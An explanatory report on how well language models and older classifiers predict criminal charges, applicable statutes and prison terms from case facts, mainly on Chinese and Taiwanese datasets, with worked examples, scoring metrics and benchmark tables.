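# How reliable large language models are at predicting criminal charges, statutes and prison terms, and what that means for courts

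## The task: from the facts of a case to charge, statute and prison term

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a written description of the case. In criminal law, the description sets out what happened, and the prediction usually has three parts: the charge (the offence of which the court convicts the defendant), the article of the criminal code that applies, and the length of the prison term. Researchers have attempted versions of the task since the 1950s, at first with statistics on small sets of cases. The task took its present form around 2017 and 2018, when Chinese groups began to train software on the judgments that China publishes online in the millions. Much of the newer work uses large language models, which are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents in ordinary language.

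Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning*, had in mind cheap legal advice for the public and a quick reference for lawyers and judges. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, report that judges already use systems for predicting articles and charges as a supplementary aid, but that no existing method predicts prison terms satisfactorily.

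### A timber fraud in Hunan

A short case from Chen and colleagues illustrates the whole task. In September 2021, in Hunan Province, a man named Deng falsely told a buyer named Shi that he owned timber and was selling it. Shi lost 50,000 yuan. Police arrested Deng on 21 December. He confessed, later compensated Shi, and obtained Shi's forgiveness.

The court convicted Deng of fraud under Article 266 of the Criminal Law and sentenced him to three years in prison, so a system given the facts above as input is fully correct if it returns "fraud, Article 266, 36 months". The system chooses the charge and the article from a list, so each is either right or wrong, but its prison term can be off by a month or by five years. The Criminal Law alone does not determine the term, because Article 266 grades fraud by whether the amount is "large" or "huge" and a Hunan court notice sets the threshold.

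Researchers can produce such examples in bulk because Chinese judgments follow a fixed layout. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgment into six parts: header, background, findings of fact, reasoning, ruling and footer. Stock phrases such as "Upon trial, it was found" and "This court believes" mark boundaries between these parts. For *MultiJustice*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025) split judgments at such phrases, used the findings of fact as input, and collected the articles, charges and terms from the parts that follow. They also masked any charge name that appeared in the facts, since a system could otherwise copy the answer.

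Masking does not remove every hint, because a judge wrote the findings of fact after hearing the evidence, for a document that ends in a conviction. In Deng's case, for example, the word "falsely" gives the system a settled answer to whether he owned the timber, which a trial may have to decide.

In a newer version of the task, Hu and colleagues give a model much the same input (the header, background and findings of fact) but have it write the court's reasoning and ruling in full. Their dataset contains 3,462 judgments from 2019 to 2024, of which 1,022 are criminal. The scoring still uses the charges, articles and punishments. A second model extracts these from the generated text, and fixed formulas compare them with the real judgment.

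### Why the task took this form

China has a civil-law system, in which courts decide cases by applying the articles of a written code. *How Does NLP Benefit Legal System* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) argues that judgment prediction suits civil-law countries such as China, France, Germany and Japan because the decision follows from the facts and the statute, so a system needs little else. For common-law countries, where courts reason from earlier decisions, the paper treats the search for similar cases as the corresponding task.

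The order of the outputs also comes from the code. *Topological Learning*, by Zhong and colleagues, describes how a civil-law judge first decides which articles are relevant, then uses them to determine the charge, and only then fixes the term. Each offence has conditions that the facts must meet. According to *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022), nearly all criminal judges in China use a four-element theory of crime, which covers the interest harmed, the act, the offender and the offender's state of mind. In an example from the 2020 survey by Zhong and colleagues, Bob borrows 2,000 yuan from Alice on an invented pretext about decorating for a wedding. The charge is fraud because he did not sell anything, but made up a fact and unlawfully took possession of someone else's property.

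Software may not have to follow this route. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (2017) found that adding relevant articles to the input improved charge prediction, as the civil-law picture would suggest. But a model given only the facts did better than one given only the articles. With enough pairs of facts and charges, a system can learn much of what courts do without using the text of the law.

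For the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the task is instead to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question, whether the court will find that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The court usually hears these complaints after the national courts have ruled. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of early 2026, the facts and legal background of recent free-speech cases, about 5,000 words each on average. They told it which article was at issue and asked whether the court had found a violation. With three different wordings of the request, GPT-5.4 agreed with the court in 77% to 82% of 22 cases. Answering "violation" every time would have scored 77%, one case fewer than the best result. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports similar accuracy in earlier studies of the court,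 from 79% on 584 cases in 2016, where half were violations and giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%, to as much as 82% on about 11,000 cases in 2019.

American research has also concentrated on who wins, often in a single top court. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) studies ordinary civil suits, adds settlement as a third outcome, and uses only documents filed before the result. Its forecasts were right for about 60% of documents, compared with 45% for always predicting the most common outcome. Neither these figures nor the Strasbourg ones apply to Chinese criminal cases, where a system chooses among up to 202 charges instead of two or three outcomes. However, the system starts from facts the court has already established, and it almost never has to account for a possible acquittal.

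### CAIL2018 and what it leaves out

Most researchers in the field test their systems on CAIL2018, a collection released for a Chinese competition in artificial intelligence and law. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built it from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the official repository of court documents, keeping only the judgments. They removed cases with more than one defendant, because these make prediction much harder, and charges and articles that occurred fewer than 30 times, such as jailbreak. They also dropped the opening articles of the Criminal Law, which contain general rules, including those on confession and repeat offending, and do not define particular offences. This left 2,676,075 cases, labelled with 183 articles, 202 charges and the prison term.

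The cases are very unevenly spread. The ten commonest charges account for 79.0% of them and the ten rarest for 0.12%.

Entrants in the competition returned a list of articles, a list of charges and a prison term in whole months (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018, *Overview of CAIL2018*). Lists were necessary because a court may convict one defendant of several offences. Many later studies simplified the task. For *Topological Learning*, Zhong and colleagues removed cases with several charges and any charge or article that appeared 100 times or fewer, and used 113,536 cases from the competition data. Chen and colleagues excluded cases with more than one charge or article, as well as death sentences, life sentences and sentences with no prison time. They sampled 82,138 of the remaining cases, which cover 42 charges, about a fifth of the original list.

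There are few acquittals to filter out. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, note that Chinese courts have acquitted in fewer than 0.1% of public prosecutions since 2010, and the usual labels do not include "not guilty". The typical test case therefore has one defendant and one offence, and conviction is certain.

Real cases often have more than one defendant. Wang and colleagues cite a Chinese dataset in which about 30% do, and they measured how well models handle such cases. They trained five language models on 4,000 cases of each type and tested them on 500. The best, InternLM2, named the charges correctly in 84.6% of cases with one defendant and one charge, but in only 56.2% of cases with several of both. Lawformer, a model built for long Chinese legal documents, fell from 81.4% to 34.8%. Part of the drop is probably due to the scoring, which counts an answer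 as wrong if it misses one of three charges. With credit for partly correct lists, InternLM2 fell much less, from 85.3% to 80.8%. Lawformer still fell by almost 20 points, so strict scoring does not explain all of its drop.

### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind of system still in use is the trained classifier. It converts the fact description into a row of numbers, for instance by counting words and giving more weight to unusual ones, or by passing the text through a neural network. It then computes a score for every charge on a fixed list and returns the highest. Researchers train it on many thousands of past cases, adjusting its internal weights until its scores favour the recorded charges. TopJudge, a 2018 system by Zhong and colleagues, follows the same order as a judge. It predicts the article first, uses that result to predict the charge, and uses both to predict the term. Because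 a classifier can only choose from its list, it cannot invent an offence or name one that the researchers filtered out.

A prompted language model has had no training on this specific task. The researcher gives it the facts and instructions, and the model writes an answer, often after step-by-step reasoning. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tests thirteen models this way on Taiwanese law, including GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. Its judgment prediction task uses first-instance criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024. Lu and colleagues tested seven models in the same way on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models. The approach works for any offence the model learned about in training, but the answer is free text, so a person or another program has to match it to an official charge name before scoring it.

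With retrieval, the model receives passages from a legal library that resemble the case or match a query, either before or while it answers. Chen and colleagues built a library of 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, more than 10.7 million criminal judgments and 200 local sentencing guidelines, and returned the three best matches for each query. In Deng's case, the useful document is the Hunan one with the threshold for a "huge" fraud, which a system that searches only statutes and past judgments can miss.

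In the last kind, researchers change the language model itself. Fine-tuning continues its training on past cases paired with their outcomes, so that it learns to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning has the model produce its own answers, scores them, and shifts it towards those that scored well. How the answers are scored matters a great deal. *JPO* (2026) adds weighted rewards for a correctly formatted answer, the articles, the charges and the sentence. Its reward for articles multiplies the share of the predicted articles that are correct by the share of the correct articles that the model found. A model that names two articles when only one of them applies therefore gets ½ × 1 = ½, which discourages it from listing everything that might fit. Chen and colleagues give 80% of the reward for placing the prison term in the right interval. The other 20% depends on a second language model's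 grade of how well the first identified the circumstances that bear on the sentence.

The evidence does not show that each of these four kinds is better than the one before. Chen and colleagues compared all of them at placing the prison term in one of ten intervals. On CAIL2018, a simple word-counting classifier was right in 42% of cases, a prompted Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, in 38%, and their own system, a much smaller Qwen3 model with retrieval and reinforcement learning, in 46%. The classifier had the advantage of training on cases from the same collection. On a different set of judgments it dropped to 33%, while the other two stayed within about two points of their earlier scores. A classifier's accuracy on familiar data may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in another court or another year.

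### How researchers score charges and articles

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the prediction matches the recorded outcome. When a few charges dominate, accuracy can be high even if the system gets most cases of the rarer charges wrong. Suppose a test has 90 thefts and 10 robberies, charges that the organisers of the 2018 competition single out as easy to confuse. A system labels 88 of the thefts correctly and calls the other two robbery. It labels two of the robberies correctly and calls the other eight theft. It gets 90 of the 100 cases right, so its accuracy is 0.90.

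Precision and recall are calculated separately for each charge. Precision is the share of the system's predictions of that charge that are correct. Recall is the share of the actual cases of that charge that the system finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low whenever either is low.

| Charge | Real cases | Predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
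|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 90 | 96 | 88 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Robbery | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

Macro-F1 and micro-F1 each combine these rows into a single number. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, here (0.95 + 0.29) ÷ 2 = 0.62, so robbery counts as much as theft. Micro-F1 pools the correct and incorrect predictions across all charges and then computes one F1, which is 0.90 here. When every case has exactly one charge and the system predicts exactly one, micro-F1 always equals accuracy. A system that answers "theft" every time also has an accuracy of 0.90, and of these measures only macro-F1, which drops to 0.47, reflects its failure to find any robberies.

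The gap between overall accuracy and performance on rare charges can be wider in practice than in this toy case. One of the first neural networks that Xiao and colleagues tried on CAIL2018 had an accuracy of 97.6% on charges but an average recall per charge of 21.4%. In the competition table that Zhong and colleagues published, the entry with the best charge scores did far better on rare charges, with a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836. The organisers ranked entries on charges and articles by the average of these two measures. Accuracy or micro-F1 is more useful to a court estimating how many errors to expect in a month's cases, provided that its caseload resembles the test set. Macro-F1 is more relevant to a defendant facing an unusual charge, though it is also an average. Macro-F1 also depends heavily on the filtering described above. Dropping rare charges removes the categories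 that pull it down, so the resulting score is not comparable with one computed over all 202 charges.

All of these scores treat the court's recorded decision as the right answer. Courts make mistakes, which appeal courts exist to correct, and *AR-BENCH* (2026) tests language models on finding, classifying and correcting errors in judgments. If a court convicted a defendant of the wrong offence, a system that predicts the legally correct charge is marked wrong. A mismatch also doesn't always mean that someone made a mistake. Raina and colleagues point out that a model may differ from the court because the case is ambiguous or because the model lacked part of the context. An accuracy of 90% means that a system agreed with the courts in nine cases out of ten. The labels in CAIL2018 don't show how often the courts' decisions were legally correct.

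## Predicting the charge and where charge errors fall

A judge chooses a charge by identifying what the defendant did, matching it to the elements of an offence, and ruling out similar offences. An and colleagues list four elements that must all be met for a theft conviction: an offender aged at least 16, harm to public or private property, stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly, and intent to take the property unlawfully.

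When predicting a charge, ruling out similar offences can take the most legal knowledge. *GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) gives the example of a defendant named Song, who bought two forged tax invoices, for 441,563 yuan in total, to document a company's rent payments. The charge is issuing false invoices, which under Article 205-1 includes having someone else issue them for you. Song also possessed forged invoices, which is a separate offence, but only as a means to the invoice fraud, and in such cases Chinese doctrine applies the heavier of the two. Illegal sale of invoices does not fit because Song was the buyer, nor does issuing false value-added-tax invoices, because these were ordinary invoices.

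A language model wrote that analysis, but Yang and colleagues had given it the correct charge and asked it to explain why the other charges don't fit. Finding the charge from the facts is harder. *AR-BENCH* tests a different task, spotting a wrong charge in a finished judgment.

A trained classifier scores all the charges at once from the whole description, without going through these steps one by one. In *ZipLJP*, Lou, Wang and colleagues make selecting the relevant conduct a separate step. Their program splits the facts into sentences, measures how close each one is in meaning to the provisions of the criminal code, and passes only the closest to a language model. A prompted language model can write out every step, but Yang and colleagues observe that, in practice, even models trained to reason at length tend to settle on the most likely charge without comparing it with similar ones.

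### What the 2026 scores measure

Between February and April 2026, Lu and colleagues ran seven models on 4,000 CAIL2018 cases, with one answer per case. They used the results as a baseline for a harder test on prosecutors' decisions about whether to charge.

| Model | Developer | Macro-F1 on charges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Alibaba | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 0.81 |
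| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI | 0.30 |

These figures are macro-F1 scores, which count every charge equally, so they do not give the share of cases decided correctly. Lu and colleagues report no accuracy for this test, and accuracy can be much higher than macro-F1. Suppose a hypothetical system has perfect precision and recall on the ten most common charges, which make up 79% of CAIL2018 cases, and precision and recall of 0.5 on each of the other 192 charges. It names the correct charge in 79 + 10.5 = 89.5% of cases, but its macro-F1 is only (10 × 1 + 192 × 0.5) ÷ 202 = 0.52.

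In real systems, accuracy can be well above or below macro-F1. An and colleagues trained several models on CAIL2018 with 462 innocent cases added. TopJudge had an accuracy of 82.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.61. FewShot, which also predicts ten legal attributes of each case, had almost the same accuracy, 82.9%, but a macro-F1 of 0.72. In tests by Lou and colleagues, TopJudge had a lower accuracy, 65.5%, but a higher macro-F1, 0.74, which can happen when the errors fall mostly on common charges. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 of 0.68 is therefore compatible with a wide range of accuracies.

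Small differences in the table also mean little. Each of the roughly 200 charges makes up about 0.005 of the average F1. If the 4,000 cases follow the proportions of the full collection, the ten rarest charges together have about five cases. A single answer can then move one of these charges' F1 from 0 to 1, and three such answers would cover the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Max.

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues published a score that comes closer to the share of correct answers. They compute F1 for each case and then average the cases. For one defendant convicted of one offence, a model that names one charge scores either 1 or 0. On 1,022 criminal judgments, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.973. Seven of the other eight models scored between 0.960 and 0.977, and the eighth, a legal-domain model called WisdomInterrogatory, scored 0.468. GPT-5.4 was level with the best models here, but it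 trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.16 in the test by Lu and colleagues, probably because it did worse on uncommon charges or on giving their official names.

The 0.97 is probably higher than a system given only the facts would score, because Hu and colleagues also gave the models each judgment's header and procedural background, which may name the offence in the indictment. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both tests, so neither set of scores reflects the best models now available.

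### Offences that differ in one element

Many wrong charges come from confusing similar offences. Lu and colleagues give an example from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the table. A village officer had falsified compensation records for land used for coal-bed gas, to the value of 47,550 yuan. The model classified this as corruption, but the prosecutors applied the article on embezzlement by company personnel.

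| | Corruption (Article 382) | Embezzlement (Article 271) |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | State functionary | Employee of a company or other organisation |
| Act | Using the position to take property | The same |
| State of mind | Intent to take it unlawfully | The same |
| Interest harmed | Public property | The organisation's property |
| Minimum amount | 30,000 yuan | 60,000 yuan |

Corruption and embezzlement involve the same act and intent here, so the charge depends on the village officer's status. Under a legislative interpretation, village officers count as state functionaries when they help the government manage compensation for land it has acquired. The prosecutors held that distributing coal-bed-gas compensation did not qualify, which left embezzlement as the possible charge. The 47,550 yuan involved was above the threshold for corruption but below the one for embezzlement, so on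 their reading there was no crime.

This is a single selected case, so it gives no error rate. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy on a group of difficult charges, some easily confused (such as robbery and snatching) and others rare, with fewer than 100 cases. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 74.5% on their full test to 60.2% on this group. For QwQ-32B, a 2025 model of the same size that reasons at length before answering, it fell only from 82.5% to 78.4%. Longer reasoning seems to help most with charges that are easily confused or rare, though the pooled figures do not show which.

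### Rare charges

The full test by Yang and colleagues is demanding because they sampled its 1,000 cases evenly across 190 charges. Each charge has about five cases, so a rare offence counts as much as theft even in plain accuracy.

Older systems do much worse on this mix. TopJudge had an accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 82.7% in the test by An and colleagues, and Lawformer had 71.3%, compared with 91.0%. The two research groups trained the systems on different sets of cases, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But one would expect systems that learn each charge from examples to do worse when they have few examples of some charges.

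BERT, a small general-purpose language model from 2018, held up far better once researchers had trained it on past cases. It scored 90.4% in the test by An and colleagues and 85.8% on the even mix. The second score was slightly higher than the 84.8% that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reached when prompted with the facts alone. Qwen2.5-72B reached 76.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute BERT's lead partly to the format, since BERT only has to choose from a fixed list, and partly to the large models' missing knowledge of unusual offences. Unofficial charge names are unlikely to be the main cause, because Yang's team converted any charge outside the list to the most similar one on it.

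For a court, this means that a model's size is a poor guide to how it will handle an unusual charge.

### Several charges and several defendants

In the *MultiJustice* experiments, Wang and colleagues found that InternLM2's accuracy was 28 points lower in cases with several defendants and several charges than in simple cases. Each complication alone lowered accuracy by only about four points. InternLM2 named the full set of charges correctly in about 80% of cases with one defendant and several charges, and it did about as well with several defendants and one charge.

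Lawformer, by contrast, lost only about three points when there were extra defendants, but 29 when there were extra charges. The other three models, all small, also lost about 30 points or more when one defendant faced several charges.

One of the dataset's examples suggests why the combination is so hard. Defendants D1 and D2 placed 27 gambling machines in Taizhou and earned 68,323 yuan. D1 placed another machine alone and paid a bribe of 2,100 yuan. Later a third defendant, D3, contacted both of them to sell more than 40 machines. The court convicted D1 of operating a gambling den and of illegal business operations. To predict D1's charges correctly, a model has to identify which acts were D1's, match them to two offences, and avoid adding a bribery charge just because the facts mention a bribe.

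In these hardest cases, all five models left out real charges more often than they added false ones. InternLM2 had a precision of 84.1% and a recall of 77.7%, while MT5, a multilingual model, had 72.7% and 57.7%. A judge relying on such a list would therefore have to look for a missing offence more often than strike out a wrong one.

Several Chinese datasets cover cases with more than one defendant. Four of them are:

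| Dataset | Cases | Charges | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAMD | 164,997 | not stated | About 30% of cases have several defendants |
| MultiLJP | 23,717 | 23 | Facts average about 3,000 characters |
| CMDL | 63,866 in the version used for *GLARE* | 164 | 3.8 defendants per case on average |
| MultiJustice | 20,000 | 306 | Equal numbers of the four case types |

In 89.6% of the multi-defendant cases in MultiLJP, the defendants received different outcomes on at least one of charge, article and term. A system that gives one answer for the whole case would get at least one defendant's outcome wrong in each of these cases.

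Scores on these datasets are hard to compare with those on CAIL2018. Lou and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2-7B, on both CAIL2018 and MultiLJP. Its charge accuracy was 74.1% on CAIL2018 and 85.4% on MultiLJP, even though the MultiLJP facts are about seven times as long. Accuracy was probably higher because MultiLJP has only 23 charges to choose from. But macro-F1 fell from 0.79 on CAIL2018 to 0.65 on MultiLJP, so the model still predicted some of those 23 charges poorly.

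### Contrast, precedents and search

Models often fail to compare similar offences. ADAPT, a 2024 method, addresses this by having a model ask questions about the case and distinguish between candidate charges before predicting. Lou and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2-7B. With ADAPT, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 77.9% on CAIL2018 and from 85.4% to 90.3% on MultiLJP. Macro-F1 rose by four and eight points, respectively.

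Their own method, which trims the facts to the legally relevant sentences, did better still on the same model, reaching 87.7% on CAIL2018. That is a gain of almost 14 points, but trimming added only 0.9 to 4.0 points on four other models. A smaller Qwen model reached 81.2% with ordinary fine-tuning alone, so the comparison figure for Qwen2-7B looks unusually low, which exaggerates the gains from both remedies.

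Retrieving precedents has larger and more consistent effects. Yang and colleagues added the five most similar past cases, with their outcomes, to the model's input. Qwen2.5-32B went from 74.5% to 88.5%, Qwen2.5-72B from 76.6% to 88.1%, and QwQ-32B from 82.5% to 89.4%. Wang and colleagues gave just one similar case to an InternLM2 model that had not been fine-tuned, and its accuracy on defendants with several charges rose from 37.2% to 58.6%. However, they took that case from the test set, and a court's archive may not contain such a close match.

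The drawback is that a model can copy the outcome of the nearest case without working out why it applies. Yang and colleagues designed GLARE to avoid this. They call it agentic, which means that the model itself decides when to call on outside tools as it reasons. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the facts and lists some preliminary charges.
2. For each of these, a program adds the three most similar charges from the same chapter of the Criminal Law, three from other chapters, and the three that most often occur alongside it in real cases.
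3. The program retrieves five precedents. Each comes with a stored explanation of why its charge applies and the neighbouring ones do not, like the one for Song.
4. The model goes through the candidates. When it lacks a rule, it searches the web, for example for how causing death by negligence differs from the crime of causing a major accident at work.

A case takes about five rounds of reasoning on average. With QwQ-32B as the underlying model, the results on single-defendant cases were:

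| Method | Accuracy, all charges | Macro-F1, all charges | Accuracy, rare or confusable charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts alone | 82.5% | 0.81 | 78.4% |
| With precedents | 89.4% | 0.87 | 84.6% |
| GLARE | 89.7% | 0.89 | 90.7% |

GLARE's advantage over plain precedents is 0.3 percentage points on the full test but six points on difficult charges, where a judge would most want help. On the multi-defendant CMDL cases, the model scored 86.5% with GLARE, 83.6% with precedents and 77.9% with neither.

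Yang and colleagues also removed the parts of GLARE one at a time. Removing either the added charges or the web search lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, to 89.6%. Removing the precedents lowered it to 80.0%, below the 82.5% that the same model achieved from the facts alone. The longer list of candidate charges and the web search therefore did not help without the precedents, and may have introduced errors. The explained precedents account for nearly all of the gain on the full test. These results do not cover the difficult charges separately, so they do not show which part matters most for those charges.

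GLARE predicts only charges and articles of law. Yang and colleagues left out prison terms because they regard sentencing as subjective and poorly suited to what language models can currently do. The gains in the table are therefore no reason to expect the same method to predict prison terms better.

### Elements or surface cues

A system could name most charges correctly by associating certain words with certain outcomes, without using the legal elements of each offence. An and colleagues tested for this by changing the one fact that separates two offences and checking whether the predicted charge changed too.

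Forcible seizure, or snatching property from someone, becomes robbery if the offender is armed. The researchers took 200 seizure cases and added to the facts that the defendant carried a knife or a baton, either of which should change the charge to robbery. BERT kept the old charge in only 14.5% of the knife cases, but in 88.0% of the baton cases. Lawformer kept it in 48.0% of the knife cases and 84.0% of the baton cases. Knives are much more common than batons in such descriptions, so BERT had apparently learned to associate the word "knife" with robbery and had not learned the rule about weapons. The results were worse for a third pair of offences. Moving a fatal traffic accident to a road closed to the public should change the charge to negligent homicide, but the five models kept the old charge in 79.5% to 98.0% of cases.

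The same study found a cue of this kind in how Lawformer handled misappropriation of funds. The model had learned to link the phrase "did not pay back the money" with the criminal act. The link is usually correct, but it fails when the phrase describes the period after the investigation began, because the crime was already complete by then and the failure to repay is not part of it.

An and colleagues then deleted every sentence about one element and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Lawformer predicted the same charge in 92% of cases without the sentences on the offender, 88% without those on the state of mind, and 71% without those on the conduct. The result for the offender is less serious, since a human reader would also assume an adult of sound mind unless the text said otherwise. The result for the conduct is more serious because the model often predicted the same offence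 when the text no longer described the criminal act.

Those models predate the current generation, but newer experiments have found similar weaknesses in small language models. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, had a model extract the offender, the victim or object, the act and the state of mind before deciding on guilt. This step raised wrong guilty verdicts from 30% to 56% of innocent cases and cut wrong not-guilty verdicts from 70% to 22% of guilty cases. The average of the two error rates fell from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 39%. Extracting the elements improved the decisions somewhat, but much of its effect was to make guilty verdicts more common.

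Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) present the largest test of this kind in *PROSE*. They built 11,478 pairs of cases covering 261 charges. Each pair contains a CAIL2018 case that supports the charge and a rewritten version in which one decisive condition has changed, so the charge no longer holds. Law students and a criminal-law professor reviewed the pairs. The model receives the facts and a charge and answers whether the facts establish that charge.

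After fine-tuning on 9,181 of these pairs, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B were correct on about 99% of new pairs. Wang, Tian and colleagues then took cases from two other collections and removed decisive facts, in some versions leaving only the accusation. The fine-tuned models still found the charge established in 94% to 97% of these unsupported cases. Before fine-tuning, they had done so in 63% and 84% of cases on the larger collection.

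The way the pairs were built may explain this. In 64% of them, the rewritten version adds a defence such as self-defence, mental illness or being under age. A model can do very well on such pairs by looking for a defence and assuming guilt when it finds none, without checking that every element of the offence is present. A targeted edit to the models' internal weights, meant to correct unsupported verdicts without changing sound ones, reduced the error to between 46% and 50%. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the result may not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro or other large models. It is a direct warning about small models that a court might fine-tune and run on its own computers, because such a model can reach 99% accuracy on cases built like the training data and still accept bare accusations as proof.

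## Identifying the applicable statute

A conviction has to rest on a provision of law, so Chinese and Taiwanese judgments cite the articles they apply, often down to the paragraph. Researchers test this step by having a system pick articles from a fixed list or by having a language model write the citations itself, as a judge would. The better systems are right in about nine cases out of ten when picking from a list, while the best model in the strictest test of written citations was right about one time in ten. Writing a full citation is harder than choosing one, but part of the gap comes from how the strict test scores answers.

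### Choosing from a list

In the list version of the task, researchers treat each article as a label and score predictions the same way as for charges. *VERDICT* (2026), which presents a judgment prediction system, also counts how often the correct label is among the top two guesses. On CAIL2018, a simple neural network's first guess was the correct article in 69.5% of cases, and its top two guesses included it in 74.2%.

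Researchers can give language models the same test. Lou and colleagues fine-tune a language model to fill in three blanks in a sentence: the article of law, the crime and the prison term in months.

On such lists, the scores for articles and charges barely differ:

| System | Test | Charge accuracy | Article accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | CAIL2018, even mix of charges | 52.1% | 52.8% |
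| BERT | CAIL2018, even mix of charges | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | CAIL2018, even mix of charges | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| QwQ-32B with GLARE | CAIL2018, even mix of charges | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2-7B with ZipLJP | CAIL2018 | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2-7B with ZipLJP | MultiLJP | 91.7% | 93.6% |

Charge and article scores are close because most articles on the list define a single offence. If the charge is fraud, for example, the article is 266. The even mix built by Yang and colleagues has 190 charges and 175 articles, so some articles cover more than one offence. Article 114 covers both arson and causing explosions, and a model that confuses the two gets the charge wrong but the article right. This probably explains why article accuracy tends to be slightly higher. Using a table to convert each predicted charge to an article would be almost as accurate as these systems, so a high article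 score adds little information beyond the charge score.

The list also leaves out much of what courts cite, because CAIL2018 has no general articles and many studies use only cases with a single article. For the timber fraud in Hunan, "Article 266" counts as a complete answer, though a judge would normally also cite Article 67, paragraph 3, the rule on confession. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) finds an average of 4.53 applicable statutes per case in LeCaRDv2, a collection of 55,192 Chinese cases.

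### Writing the citation

Hu and colleagues tested this fuller version by having nine models write the reasoning and ruling for real cases. They told the models to give official titles and article numbers and not to make up citations they were unsure of, and they included three worked examples to show the format. The scoring program converts different names for the same statute to a standard form, then compares the articles the model cited with those the court cited. It doesn't check which paragraph of an article is cited.

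The eight models that scored at least 0.96 on charges had an average F1 of only 0.50 to 0.75 on statutes. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.746, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, September 2025) 0.677 and GPT-5.4 0.642. For example, if a court cites four articles and a model cites five, three of which match the court's, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. So models that almost always name the right offence still miss some of the provisions the court cited or add ones it didn't.

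Models are worse at identifying a provision's paragraph number than its article number. For *CLaw*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected all 306 of China's national statutes, including earlier versions, and divided them into 64,849 entries down to the subparagraph. They gave ten models from late 2024 and early 2025 the text of a provision and the version of the law it came from, and asked for the provision's number. The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 56.1% of the time, and the fourth-best model only 24.1%. Across the ten models, paragraph accuracy was about a third of article accuracy.

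These figures cover every national statute, including many obscure ones, and models probably know the Criminal Law better than most of the others. But the kinds of mistake they made matter in criminal cases too. When asked to recite provisions, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mixed in text from other articles, made small changes that altered the legal meaning, or quoted an outdated version. In the numbering test, it could attach the wrong number to a real provision.

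### The Taiwanese test

*TW-LegalBench* has the lowest scores. It uses a sample of 14,325 first-instance criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024, all with separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning. The sample covers more than 700 offence categories. The test set contains five cases from each of the 107 categories with at least ten cases, 535 in all, so common offences count no more than unusual ones.

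Each model received only the facts, with no worked examples, and had to reason step by step and write the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the ruling. A program then searched the original judgment and the model's answer for citations using regular expressions, which are search patterns such as the word "Article" followed by a number. It recorded up to four levels of each citation: article, paragraph, subparagraph and item.

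A citation can fail in two ways. The provision may not exist, or it may exist but not apply to the case. *TW-LegalBench* calls these Type I and Type II errors, terms that have a different meaning in statistics. It gives rates for twelve models, the newest of which, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025:

| Model | Correct | Does not exist | Exists but does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 9.9% | 15.1% | 75.0% |
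| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7% | 24.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 12.3% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 15.5% | 81.8% |
| Breeze-7B | 2.6% | 13.8% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4% | 16.8% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 24.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.1% | 12.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6% | 15.8% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 28.3% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.3% | 18.7% | 81.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 9.9% | 89.8% |

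Each model's three rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are apparently shares of the citations the model wrote. If so, the rates do not penalize a model for leaving out a provision that the court applied.

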